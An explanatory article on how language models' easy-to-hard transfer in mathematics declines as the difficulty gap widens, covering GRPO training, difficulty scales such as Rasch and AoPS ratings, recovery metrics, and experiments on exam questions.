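# How easy-to-hard transfer in mathematical reasoning declines as the difficulty gap widens

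## What easy-to-hard transfer is and how its decline is measured

Easy-to-hard transfer is a model's improvement on hard problems after training or supervision on easier ones only. The models are large language models, which first learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing (pretraining) and then go through smaller rounds of training for particular tasks. The easy problems are introduced in these later rounds. Researchers usually study transfer in mathematics because its problems range from primary school to research level, and a program can check the answers to many of them.

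Easy-to-hard transfer matters in practice because good labels for hard problems are scarce. People can reliably judge solutions to easy problems, but on hard problems they are slow, expensive and often wrong. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point to evidence that even doctoral students and holders of doctorates can err as much as 40% of the time on sufficiently specialised physics questions. A model trained on such answers learns the mistakes too. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of giving a system a useful training signal on work that its supervisors cannot judge. One hope is to do without hard labels. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, ask whether people can supervise only easier tasks and still obtain a model that excels at harder ones. If they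 can, the next question is how far easy supervision carries as the difficulty gap widens. The difficulty gap is the distance, on some stated scale, between the training problems and the test problems.

Experimenters need the right answers to tell whether a model has solved a hard problem, so they use problems that people have already solved and withhold the solutions from training. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can answer reliably. A model given only easy examples in an experiment has also probably seen a good deal of hard mathematics during pretraining, and Hase and colleagues could not rule out that it had seen the test questions themselves. They suspect that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it new skills. These experiments therefore measure how much easy supervision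 adds to a pretrained model, not how much could be learned from easy problems alone.

### Training methods

In the lightest method, the experimenter puts a few solved problems, called in-context examples, in the prompt before the question. The model follows their pattern when it answers, and its weights stay the same. Hase and colleagues used eight or ten examples at a time and, like most of the literature on transfer, count this as a form of training.

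Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce the worked solutions it is given. Including the steps in those solutions improves accuracy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when fine-tuned to write out its steps, but 5.2% when fine-tuned to give the answer directly. Somebody has to write those steps, and few people can do so for hard problems.

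Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only the final answers. The model makes its own attempts, a program checks each one, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. The checking program is a verifier, which is any model or program that judges whether a solution, or a step in it, is correct. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of models. The reward there was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The training set included about 15,000 math problems, half from a collection of school exercises and half from a collection of competition questions.

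GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the RLVR algorithm that recurs most often in work on mathematics. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it, at that time with a learned model supplying the rewards. For each problem the model produces a group of attempts, and the algorithm scores every attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

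A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used groups of 16 attempts per question when training a model with GRPO and simple rule-based checks of the answer. If 4 of the 16 are right and earn a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25, and each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The training procedure in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore discards any group without at least one success and one failure.

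A model that solves a problem one time in ten has about an 81% chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts. That chance falls to 15% if the model solves the problem one time in a hundred, and to under 2% if it solves it one time in a thousand. So there are two reasons to train on easier problems. People may be unable to label the hard ones, and even with perfect labels the model may succeed on them too rarely to learn anything.

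### The rungs of difficulty

GSM8K, usually the easiest dataset in these comparisons, is a set of 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues commissioned from human writers. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. One example in the paper has a wrong solution. Six people at a party have 36 cans of soda. Three of them drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five. The printed solution includes a stray 3 in the total and gives 11 cans left over, but the right answer is 14. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so even the labels on easy problems are not perfectly reliable.

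*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the next dataset, MATH, which contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, graded from level 1 to level 5. A typical hard problem asks for the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i. Each problem has a single final answer in a fixed format, so a program can mark it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. The student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, while a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) got 18 and missed the other two through arithmetic slips. Language models at the time scored between 3% and 7%, and Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, on existing trends, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%.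 Three years later, Shao and colleagues reached 51.7% with a model of 7 billion parameters, so any label of "hard" in this literature needs a date.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a more selective high-school contest of fifteen questions, each with a whole-number answer. It became the standard test for models trained with RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its model's average score on the 2024 exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Such a rise counts as easy-to-hard transfer only to the extent that the training problems were easier than the AIME's, which cannot be determined from the score alone.

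The national olympiads and the IMO are harder than the AIME and require written proofs. A program cannot mark a proof by comparing it with an answer key, so a human expert, a trained verifier or a formal proof checker has to judge it. FrontierMath, the hardest benchmark here, was developed by the research organisation Epoch AI and consists of original problems ranging up to research level, but a program can check its answers. A model may therefore score higher on FrontierMath than on an easier set of proofs simply because the two are marked differently, so a trend line across all these benchmarks would mix the effect of difficulty with the effect of marking.

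### Scales of difficulty

Ranking benchmarks by difficulty shows which are harder, but not by how much. Researchers measure the gaps with several kinds of scale, which measure different quantities.

School grade is the simplest measure of difficulty. Hase and colleagues sorted science questions by the grade in which American pupils meet them, from third to eighth, and compared high-school questions with college ones. This scale is easy to explain and reflects who could label the questions. But it mixes difficulty with the order in which topics are taught, since a college question may ask only for a fact that schools do not teach.

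Expert ratings avoid that fault. The most widely used scale for competition mathematics comes from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an online school and forum, and runs from 1 to 10. *Omni-MATH* (2024), a collection of olympiad-level problems, takes its ratings directly from the AoPS page wherever that page lists the contest. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) and *Less is More Tokens* (2025) instead have a language model assign levels using the AoPS scale, which is cheaper but introduces the model's own errors. The scale places the first questions of the AIME at level 2, the last three at level 6, and olympiad problems at about level 5 and above.

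Hendrycks and colleagues also followed AoPS in setting the five levels of MATH, but they put AIME problems at level 5, so that single level contains problems that span five levels of the other scale. They also set the levels within each subject, so level 5 includes both the hardest prealgebra problems and the hardest precalculus problems. Sun and colleagues treat levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, which is sensible, but the difficulty gap between the two groups has no definite width.

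Counting the steps in a solution looks more objective. Hase and colleagues called GSM8K problems easy if they took two or three steps and hard if they took six to eleven, but Cobbe and colleagues, who made the dataset, put the maximum at eight. Even in school arithmetic, the count apparently depends on what counts as a step. It also treats all steps alike, which is tolerable for a chain of multiplications but much less so for a proof that depends on one idea.

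Other scales don't rely on human opinion. The most direct is the model's own success rate, which is the fraction of many sampled attempts at a problem that are correct. This rate governs learning under GRPO, as the arithmetic above shows, but it is specific to one model and changes during training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a more stable variant, which defines a question's difficulty by the smallest model that, like every larger one, answers it correctly. The paper also uses chess puzzles with Elo ratings, the same kind of rating used to rank chess players. A website computes a puzzle's rating by treating each attempt as a game between the puzzle and the person.

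Item response theory (IRT) applies much the same idea to a whole examination. It takes a table of right and wrong answers, with solvers along one side and questions along the other, and estimates the ability of every solver and the difficulty of every question together. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used language models as the solvers: for GSM8K alone they gathered the answers of 5,870 models to 1,319 questions. They relied on the simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct answer is

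P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A solver whose ability equals the difficulty of the question succeeds half the time. The chance of success is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 27% when it is one unit below, and just under 5% when it is three units below. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so a gap of two units means the same anywhere on the scale, which makes IRT attractive for studying a widening gap.

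The Rasch model assumes that if one problem is harder than another for one model, it is harder for every model, whatever their strengths in algebra or geometry. It also cannot place a problem that every solver fails, because the results then set no upper limit on its difficulty, and this is an obstacle for research mathematics. Kordi and colleagues found that human and model difficulty scales agree only weakly, so the choice between them depends on the purpose. The model's scale is presumably better for predicting what a model will learn, while the human scale matters for deciding which problems people can supervise.

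### Accuracy, gain and recovery

Reports that transfer "declines" may refer to any of three measures. Accuracy is the share of hard problems that a model solves. Gain is the improvement over the untrained model, where "untrained" means a pretrained model that has had no examples of the task. Recovery is that improvement as a share of what training on hard problems would have given. Hase and colleagues call their version of it the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

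SGR = (easy-trained score − untrained score) / (hard-trained score − untrained score)

All the scores come from the same hard test problems. An SGR of 100% means easy training did as well as hard training, and 0% means it did no better than no training. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, SGR was usually between 70% and 100%.

An invented example shows how far the measures can part company. A researcher tests models at two levels of difficulty, both above the training problems, and obtains these scores:

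| Test level | Untrained | Easy-trained | Hard-trained | Gain from easy training | Recovery (SGR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15 points | 75% |
| Harder | 5% | 12.5% | 15% | 7.5 points | 75% |

The easy-trained model's accuracy falls from 55% to 12.5%, and its gain halves, but its recovery is 75% at both levels (15/20 and 7.5/10). A researcher could therefore correctly report that transfer breaks down or that it holds steady, depending on whether they plot accuracy or recovery. Accuracy falls mainly because the problems are harder, and it would fall regardless of how, or whether, a model was trained. Recovery removes that effect by comparing the model with others on the same problems.

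Even the halved gain is ambiguous. On the Rasch scale, moving from 40% to 55% takes an increase in ability of about 0.6 units, while moving from 5% to 12.5% takes a full unit, so by this measure easy training helped the model more at the harder level. The same increase in ability changes a score more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. One unit raises a score of 50% by 23 points but a score of 5% by only 7.5. Training that helps equally at every level should therefore produce smaller percentage-point gains as starting scores fall toward zero, so a shrinking gain does not by itself show that the benefit of easy problems declines.

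Averages can hide a gain of zero or less. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on chess puzzles rated below various cut-offs, from 800 to 1,300. These models beat the untrained ones over the whole test set, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2,000, they did about as well as the untrained models or slightly worse. Experimenters have to report the gain separately at each level of difficulty to see a decline.

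### Where recovery misleads

SGR is sensitive to score errors when its denominator, the difference D between the hard-trained and untrained scores, is small. An error of one point in the easy-trained score shifts SGR by 1/D. In the example above, D is 20 points at the easier level and 10 at the harder level, so a two-point error shifts SGR by 10 percentage points at the easier level and 20 at the harder level.

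Suppose a third, still harder level has 500 test problems. The untrained model solves 5 of them, the easy-trained model 9 and the hard-trained model 10. SGR is 4/5, or 80%, which looks similar to the results at the earlier levels. If the easy-trained model had solved one fewer, SGR would be 60%. If the hard-trained model had instead solved two fewer, SGR would be 133%, and if it had solved only 5, SGR would be undefined. Chance alone could easily produce any of these outcomes.

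Hase and colleagues report an SGR of 0.96 ± 0.10 for school science questions sorted by grade (1,588 hard test items), 0.72 ± 0.93 for trivia questions that require several facts (427 hard items), and 0.79 ± 0.60 for the hard part of GSM8K. The trivia interval runs from below zero to well above one, so easy training could be anything from useless to better than hard training. Small denominators, small test sets and the random choice of examples all contribute to these margins. As the difficulty gap widens, trained and untrained scores both fall towards zero and D shrinks. SGR is therefore least reliable at the far end of the curve, where its shape is of most interest, and an abrupt drop there may be only noise.

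The untrained score is also a problem because it depends on the prompt. Llama-2-70B, the main model in the study by Hase and colleagues, solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems when told to think step by step but given no examples. With eight examples in the prompt, it solved 56%. The examples probably showed it how to set out and finish an answer rather than teaching it arithmetic. Suppose easy examples bring such a model to 50% and hard ones to 56%. Recovery is then 88% if the untrained score is 4.8%, but 63% if a better prompt raises the untrained score to 40%. On two other datasets, Hase and colleagues tested whether examples that only demonstrate the format could explain their results, and concluded that they could not. They did not run this test on GSM8K.

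A related measure uses a different baseline altogether. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the subject of the study by Burns and colleagues, a small model stands in for the fallible human supervisor. The experimenter trains it on correct answers, has it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included, and then fine-tunes a much larger model on those labels. The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

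PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling score − weak score)

The weak score is the small supervisor's score, and the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. The formula is similar to SGR and easily confused with it, but a PGR of zero means that the large model does no better than its supervisor after training, while an SGR of zero means that it has learned nothing useful from the supervision.

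The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Suppose the supervisor scores 30%, and the large model scores 50% before any training, 55% after training on the supervisor's labels, and 60% after training on correct labels. PGR is 25/30, or 83%, but recovery measured from the untrained model is 5/10, or 50%. Hase and colleagues used the untrained model as their baseline because they found that a large model with no training often far outperforms a small trained one. In chess, Burns and colleagues found that some large models did worse after training on a very weak supervisor's labels than before. The loss doesn't show up in PGR as long as the model still matches its supervisor. Because the baselines and the kinds of supervision differ, a high PGR is not evidence of a high SGR. A weak supervisor makes mistakes on all sorts of problems, whereas the labels in easy-to-hard transfer are correct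 but don't cover the hard problems.

Sun and colleagues reported plain accuracy instead of either ratio. They had found that models trained only on the easier levels of MATH, particularly with reinforcement learning, sometimes outperformed models trained on all five levels. In those cases recovery exceeds 100%, so the model trained on all five levels does not set an upper limit. Even with a shared formula, their results would not be directly comparable with those of Hase and colleagues, who trained the comparison model only on hard problems.

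The denominator of the SGR favours hard training because the hard-trained model in these experiments learns from correct solutions to hard problems. A shortage of such solutions is the reason for training on easy problems. In practice, many of the hard problems would have wrong labels, and a model trained on them would score lower. Even at an SGR of 75%, easy training may therefore do as well as any hard training available in practice.

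## What theory predicts about the shape of the decline

The invented scores above keep recovery at 75% at both levels, but real scores may not. Four simple explanations for failure on hard problems imply different curves. Training may raise a model's ability by the same amount at every difficulty; small errors may compound over a long solution; a problem may need an idea that the model lacks; or the training signal may vanish when the training problems are too hard. All four could operate at once, and researchers can seldom distinguish them using a curve of average accuracy.

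### A uniform shift in ability

Suppose that, on the Rasch scale, easy training raises ability by 1 unit and hard training raises it by 1.5, whatever the test problem. Let o be the untrained model's odds on a problem, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. Easy training then multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72, and hard training by e^1.5, or about 4.48. Turning the odds back into scores, with score = odds / (1 + odds), and putting the scores into the SGR formula gives

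SGR = (e − 1) / (e^1.5 − 1) × (1 + e^1.5 × o) / (1 + e × o) ≈ 0.494 × (1 + 4.48o) / (1 + 2.72o)

On very easy problems o is very large, the last fraction approaches 4.48/2.72, and SGR approaches 81%. On very hard problems o is close to zero, the last fraction approaches 1, and SGR levels off near 49%.

| Untrained | Easy-trained | Hard-trained | Gain from easy training | Recovery (SGR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
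| 90% | 96.1% | 97.6% | 6.1 points | 80% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 81.8% | 23.1 points | 73% |
| 20% | 40.5% | 52.8% | 20.5 points | 62% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 19.1% | 7.5 points | 53% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 1.7 points | 50% |

Recovery falls by 30 points even though easy training supplies two-thirds as much ability as hard training in every row, so a fall of that size does not show that transfer weakens with distance. A fall towards zero requires either the shift from easy training to shrink as the problems get harder or the benefit of hard training to grow. If the shift from easy training shrinks to 0.5 units on the hardest problems, recovery there is about 19%, and at 0.1 units it is about 3%. If easy training is still worth 1 unit but hard training is worth 3, recovery on the hardest problems is 9%.

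Comparing the logarithm of the odds distinguishes these cases. Under a uniform shift, the easy-trained model's log odds exceed the untrained model's by 1 at every level, so a difference that falls with difficulty is evidence that easy training transfers less to harder problems. Measuring this difference takes many problems. With 500 problems at the hardest level in the table, the untrained model would solve about 5 and the easy-trained model about 13, so the margin of error on the difference in log odds would be about one unit either way, as large as the shift itself.

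### Errors that compound over steps

The Rasch formula treats a problem as a single step. Suppose instead that a solution has n steps, all of which must be right, and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Accuracy is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99, it is 90% at 10 steps, 61% at 50 and 13% at 200. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes this exponential decline as an "accuracy law" for an ideal reasoning model. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of one half, that is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 138 when p is 0.995, so halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps.

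In this model, recovery falls toward zero as problems get longer, even though easy training improves every step equally. Suppose p is 0.98 for the untrained model, 0.99 after easy training and 0.995 after hard training. Recovery is then 65% at 10 steps, 58% at 50, 33% at 200 and 8% at 500. Once the untrained score is negligible, recovery is roughly (0.99/0.995)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. A uniform ability shift would instead leave recovery near 49%, so results on very long problems could distinguish the two accounts. The difference may be hard to measure, however, because at 500 steps the easy-trained model solves only 0.7% of the problems and the hard-trained model 8%.

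*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through many actions. It measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs for it, and models the agent as having a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as its half-life. The data came from the research organisation METR, whose *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a larger gap, with the 80% lengths between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% lengths.

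In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a more flexible formula, in which the chance of getting through t minutes is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. A k of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a k below 1 gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6. On tasks four times as long as those an agent completes half the time, a constant rate implies 6% success and a k of 0.6 implies 20%, so agents do better on very long tasks than a constant rate predicts.

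A mixture of tasks with different failure rates can also produce the flatter curve, even if the rate does not fall within any task. Take equal numbers of problems with p = 0.98 and p = 0.999. Average accuracy at 50 steps is 66%. A single constant rate would then give 19% at 200 steps, but the mixture gives 42%, because the problems with p = 0.999 keep the average up. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual fitted curve can be compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Repeated attempts help distinguish these cases. If the rate is constant, the chance that two attempts at a task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task twice as long. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling rate in any model. For five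 leading models in one of the two data releases, the evidence pointed towards a rising rate. The result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.

If p falls as the solution grows, the decline is steeper than exponential. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses an error rate that rises linearly with depth. Suppose the rate rises from 1% to 3% over 200 steps. Accuracy is then 90% at 10 steps, 53% at 50 and 1.7% at 200, whereas a constant 1% rate would give 90%, 61% and 13%. The curve is still smooth, but on a coarse plot it could look like a sudden drop. Measurements on artificial tasks favour a falling p. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rejected constant, independent errors on all 19 of their curves.

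Self-correction, even when rare, can keep accuracy from falling to zero. *Faith and Fate* (2023) shows that if a model errs with probability ε at each step and returns from a wrong state to a right one with probability at most c, its success rate approaches a limit of at most c/(c + ε) as problems get longer. With errors on 1% of steps and a 0.1% chance of repair at each later step, the limit is 9%.

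### Missing ideas

The compounding-error explanation fits long calculations, but a competition problem often depends on one idea or fact. Success on such a problem may drop abruptly, from nearly every attempt for a model that has the idea or fact to none for a model that lacks it.

Average accuracy over many problems can decline smoothly even if the model always solves or always fails each one. If 10% of the problems at one level need an idea that the model lacks, 25% at the next level and 45% at the one after, and the model solves the rest, accuracy is 90%, 75% and 55%. The average matches the Rasch curve exactly if the ability each problem requires varies around its labelled difficulty in a bell-shaped logistic distribution. So a smooth average is not evidence that performance on each problem declines gradually.

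Repeated attempts can again show whether a model's successes are spread evenly across problems or concentrated in some of them. If average accuracy is 50% and every problem is a coin toss, two attempts both succeed on 25% of the problems. If the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, that figure is 50%. Real results fall between these extremes. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's software tasks in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for a model with 9 billion parameters on GSM8K. The model never solved 57.5% of the problems, always solved 22.5%, and had an average success rate of 32.5%. These figures are exactly consistent with two attempts per problem, so "never" probably means that the model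 failed twice. Even so, the two attempts would have agreed on 80% of the problems, compared with 56% if all the problems had been equally hard.

Problems probably don't divide cleanly into possible and impossible ones, though. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attempts at 128 MATH problems and found that success rates tapered off towards zero, with a long tail of problems that the models solved very rarely. With too few attempts, a very low chance of success can look like a missing idea. A model with a 13% chance of completing a 200-step calculation correctly has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while a model that lacks a necessary fact gains nothing from the extra attempts.

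If missing ideas are the main obstacle, no formula determines how recovery declines. Suppose hard training would let a model solve 20 more problems out of 100 at each of two difficulty levels. At the lower level, 15 of those 20 need only ideas that easy training also supplies, so recovery is 75%. At the higher level, only 4 do, so recovery is 20%. Whether recovery falls gradually between the two levels depends on how the necessary ideas are distributed across levels. That distribution depends on the mathematics and the training set, not the learning algorithm.

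### Rewards that vanish during training

Training problems can also be too hard for a model to learn from, since GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each group has G attempts, the expected share of such groups is (1 − p)^G. For G = 8, that is 6% when p is 0.3, 78% when p is 0.03, and 98% when p is 0.003.

Estimating the loss of signal from the average success rate gives too low a figure. For success rate p and group size G, the share of groups without a signal, whether all right or all wrong, is p^G + (1 − p)^G. This share is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises ever more steeply towards 0 and 1, so a mixture of very easy and very hard problems leaves more groups without a signal than a uniform set with the same average. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, a uniform success rate of 25% would have left 32% of groups of four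 without a signal. In the training log, the share was 69%, and most of those groups were all wrong. After 200 training steps, accuracy had risen only from 25.5% to 28.4%. It reached 81.7% with groups of eight, and 73.8% with groups of four and a fixed score of +1 for each right attempt and −1 for each wrong one, which gives every group a signal. All three runs used the same problems, so the small gain in the first is weak evidence about whether the model could learn from them.

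In a transfer experiment, vanishing reward affects the hard-trained model first. Suppose the untrained model scores 5% and easy training raises it to 12%, but hard training raises it only to 7% because nearly every group fails. Easy training gains 7 points and hard training gains 2, so recovery is 7/2, or 350%. Vanishing reward can therefore make recovery rise as the gap widens, the opposite of what the other accounts predict. Researchers could identify this cause from a training log full of all-wrong groups, and supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions should remove the effect. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes an intermediate remedy, in which the model is given the start of a reference solution to finish. This made many of the previously unusable problems learnable, but it requires solutions to hard problems, and those solutions are scarce.

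Vanishing reward can also make progress abrupt. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified transformer that can already carry out single steps and must learn to chain them, with a reward only for the right final state. Beyond a critical number of steps, the learning signal at the start of training is exponentially small. Supervised fine-tuning on the intermediate steps avoids this problem. If the training set mixes problems of several lengths, each only a few times longer than the last, progress on one length makes the next learnable and training advances steadily. If the lengths are far apart, the model masters one, makes almost no progress on the next for a long time, and then learns it quickly.

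These jumps occur over training time, not over difficulty, but the two are easy to confuse. If training stopped during a plateau, a plot of accuracy against length would show a sharp drop just beyond the last length the model had mastered, and further training would move that drop. The theorems cover a network with a single attention layer and a training set that includes the long problems, so they apply only indirectly to easy-to-hard transfer.

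### Jumps that come from scoring

The scoring method may also cause an abrupt change. The best-known dispute about this concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and argues that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes many of these jumps in performance to the choice of metric. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit.

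Suppose an addition problem has a five-digit answer, and three models of increasing size get each digit right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The share of completely correct answers is the fifth power of these numbers, or 3%, 17% and 59%. Accuracy per digit rises by the same amount each time, but accuracy on complete answers seems to jump. The arithmetic is the same as for compounding errors, with digits in place of steps, and it also applies when the horizontal axis shows difficulty instead of model size.

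Some jumps remain even when the metric gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice exams and scored the probability they gave to the right option. Performance still turned upwards at a particular point in pretraining. Partial-credit metrics can also measure the wrong thing. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a metric favoured by Schaeffer and colleagues, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the right answer. On a word-unscrambling test, it barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and correlated weakly with getting the answer exactly right. In mathematics, people often care about the all-or-nothing score, since one false step makes a proof invalid. Partial scores help explain a jump but don't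 reduce its practical consequences.

### Cliffs that come from the scale

The choice of horizontal axis can also make a steady decline look like a sudden collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, and n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates that a model with an error rate of only 0.1% per move would solve the 10-disk puzzle, with its 1,023 moves, about 36% of the time. The same calculation gives 88% for 7 disks, 60% for 9, 13% for 11 and under 2% for 12. Accuracy collapses within a few disks when plotted against the number of disks, but the same results plotted against the number of moves show an exponential decline with a constant error rate.

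Changing the difficulty scale can also make a decline look gentler. METR plots success against the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task, and Ord points out that an exponential decline looks S-shaped on that axis. Any scale that keeps the problems in the same order is possible, so the choice of scale can make almost any decline look abrupt, or spread a steep one over many units.

We can therefore call a decline "smooth" or "abrupt" only on a scale that has equal units and is defined independently of the model's success. Steps, digits and human minutes come close, because an experimenter can measure them before the model attempts the problem. AoPS ratings are also fixed in advance, but the difference in difficulty between levels 3 and 4 may not equal that between levels 7 and 8. A Rasch scale partly builds in a gradual decline for the solvers used to fit it, because the fitting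 procedure places the problems so that those solvers' success rates follow the logistic curve as closely as possible. A newly trained model from outside that group could still show an abrupt decline if its success rate fell more steeply than the curve.

Measuring difficulty in steps requires defining a step. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated logic problems with computer-checkable proofs and measured depth by the number of distinct states a proof passes through. This count includes the dead ends of their search procedure, so a different procedure would give the same problem a different depth. The tested depths also have to be close together, since testing only at 50 and 400 steps cannot show whether accuracy fell gradually in between.

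Relabelling the difficulty axis can change the steepness of the curve, but it cannot change recovery on a given set of problems, including whether it reaches zero. Recovery on each set is therefore still meaningful on a rough scale such as the AoPS ratings, although the steepness is not.

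## Experiments on existing exam questions

Exam questions are the easiest material to use for a transfer experiment because they come with answers and often with a school grade or another label of difficulty. Experiments with them have produced conflicting results. In January 2024, Hase and colleagues reported that training on easy questions usually gives most of the benefit of training on hard ones. In November 2025, Kordi and colleagues reported that training helps mostly on questions close in difficulty to the training questions, and can worsen performance on questions further away. The two groups used different difficulty scales, kinds of model and baselines, and some of those choices could reverse the conclusion.

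### High recovery between broad groups

Earlier evidence had favoured hard examples. Hase and colleagues cite Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), who found that BERT, an early language model, did worse on commonsense questions after training on easy ones. They also cite Fu and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-3 did better on GSM8K when the examples in its prompt had more steps. But training on easy examples can still be far better than no training, even when it is worse than training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of easy training, hard training and no training.

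They used four sets of questions: American school science (ARC), yes-or-no trivia that requires several facts (StrategyQA), GSM8K, and a selection from the exam collection MMLU. The MMLU selection covered high-school and college mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. Only GSM8K is purely mathematical. They measured difficulty by school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how low a probability several models with about 7 billion parameters assigned to the right answer. Each set had labels for only some of these measures.

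Hase and colleagues mainly used Llama-2-70b, a base model, meaning it was pretrained but not further trained to follow instructions. Besides putting examples in the prompt, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input, and used QLoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small number of added weights. Both methods used 160 training questions. A larger training set would have left too few hard questions for the test, since the MMLU selection has only 603 at college level.

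With examples in the prompt, SGR was at least 70% on every human measure of difficulty tested. On college questions with high-school examples, it was 97% ± 59 points, which is compatible with anything from modest recovery to easy examples working better than hard ones. On MMLU, SGR was near 100% for all three sizes of Llama-2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

On GSM8K, the raw accuracies are more informative than the ratio. Llama-2-70b solved 23.7% of the problems with six or more steps when its prompt contained two- and three-step examples, 24.7% with four- and five-step examples, and 28.2% with examples as hard as the test problems. The 4.5-point gap between the easiest and hardest examples amounts to about 15 of the 333 hard problems. Without examples, the model solved under 5% of GSM8K as a whole, so having any examples mattered far more than how hard they were. Even so, transfer looked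 weaker on GSM8K than on the other sets. Hase and colleagues don't include it in their list of sets on which SGR stayed above 70% with QLoRA.

To widen the gap, the researchers kept the college questions as the test and took the training questions from lower grades. With examples in the prompt, SGR was 74% after eighth-grade examples and 57% after third-grade ones. The fall from 97% to 74% is hard to interpret because the eighth-grade questions come from ARC, so the source and the mix of subjects changed along with the grade. The third-grade questions also come from ARC, so the fall from 74% to 57% is a cleaner measure of the effect of a wider grade gap.

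That fall is probably small in absolute terms. Ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8% over the whole MMLU selection. If the rise is also about 8.5 points on the college questions alone, 17 points of SGR amount to about 1.4 points of accuracy, or 9 questions out of 603. Hase and colleagues say only that performance "may begin to decline" when the gap is large enough, which seems right. The test also mixes five subjects, and the curve for mathematics alone could be quite different.

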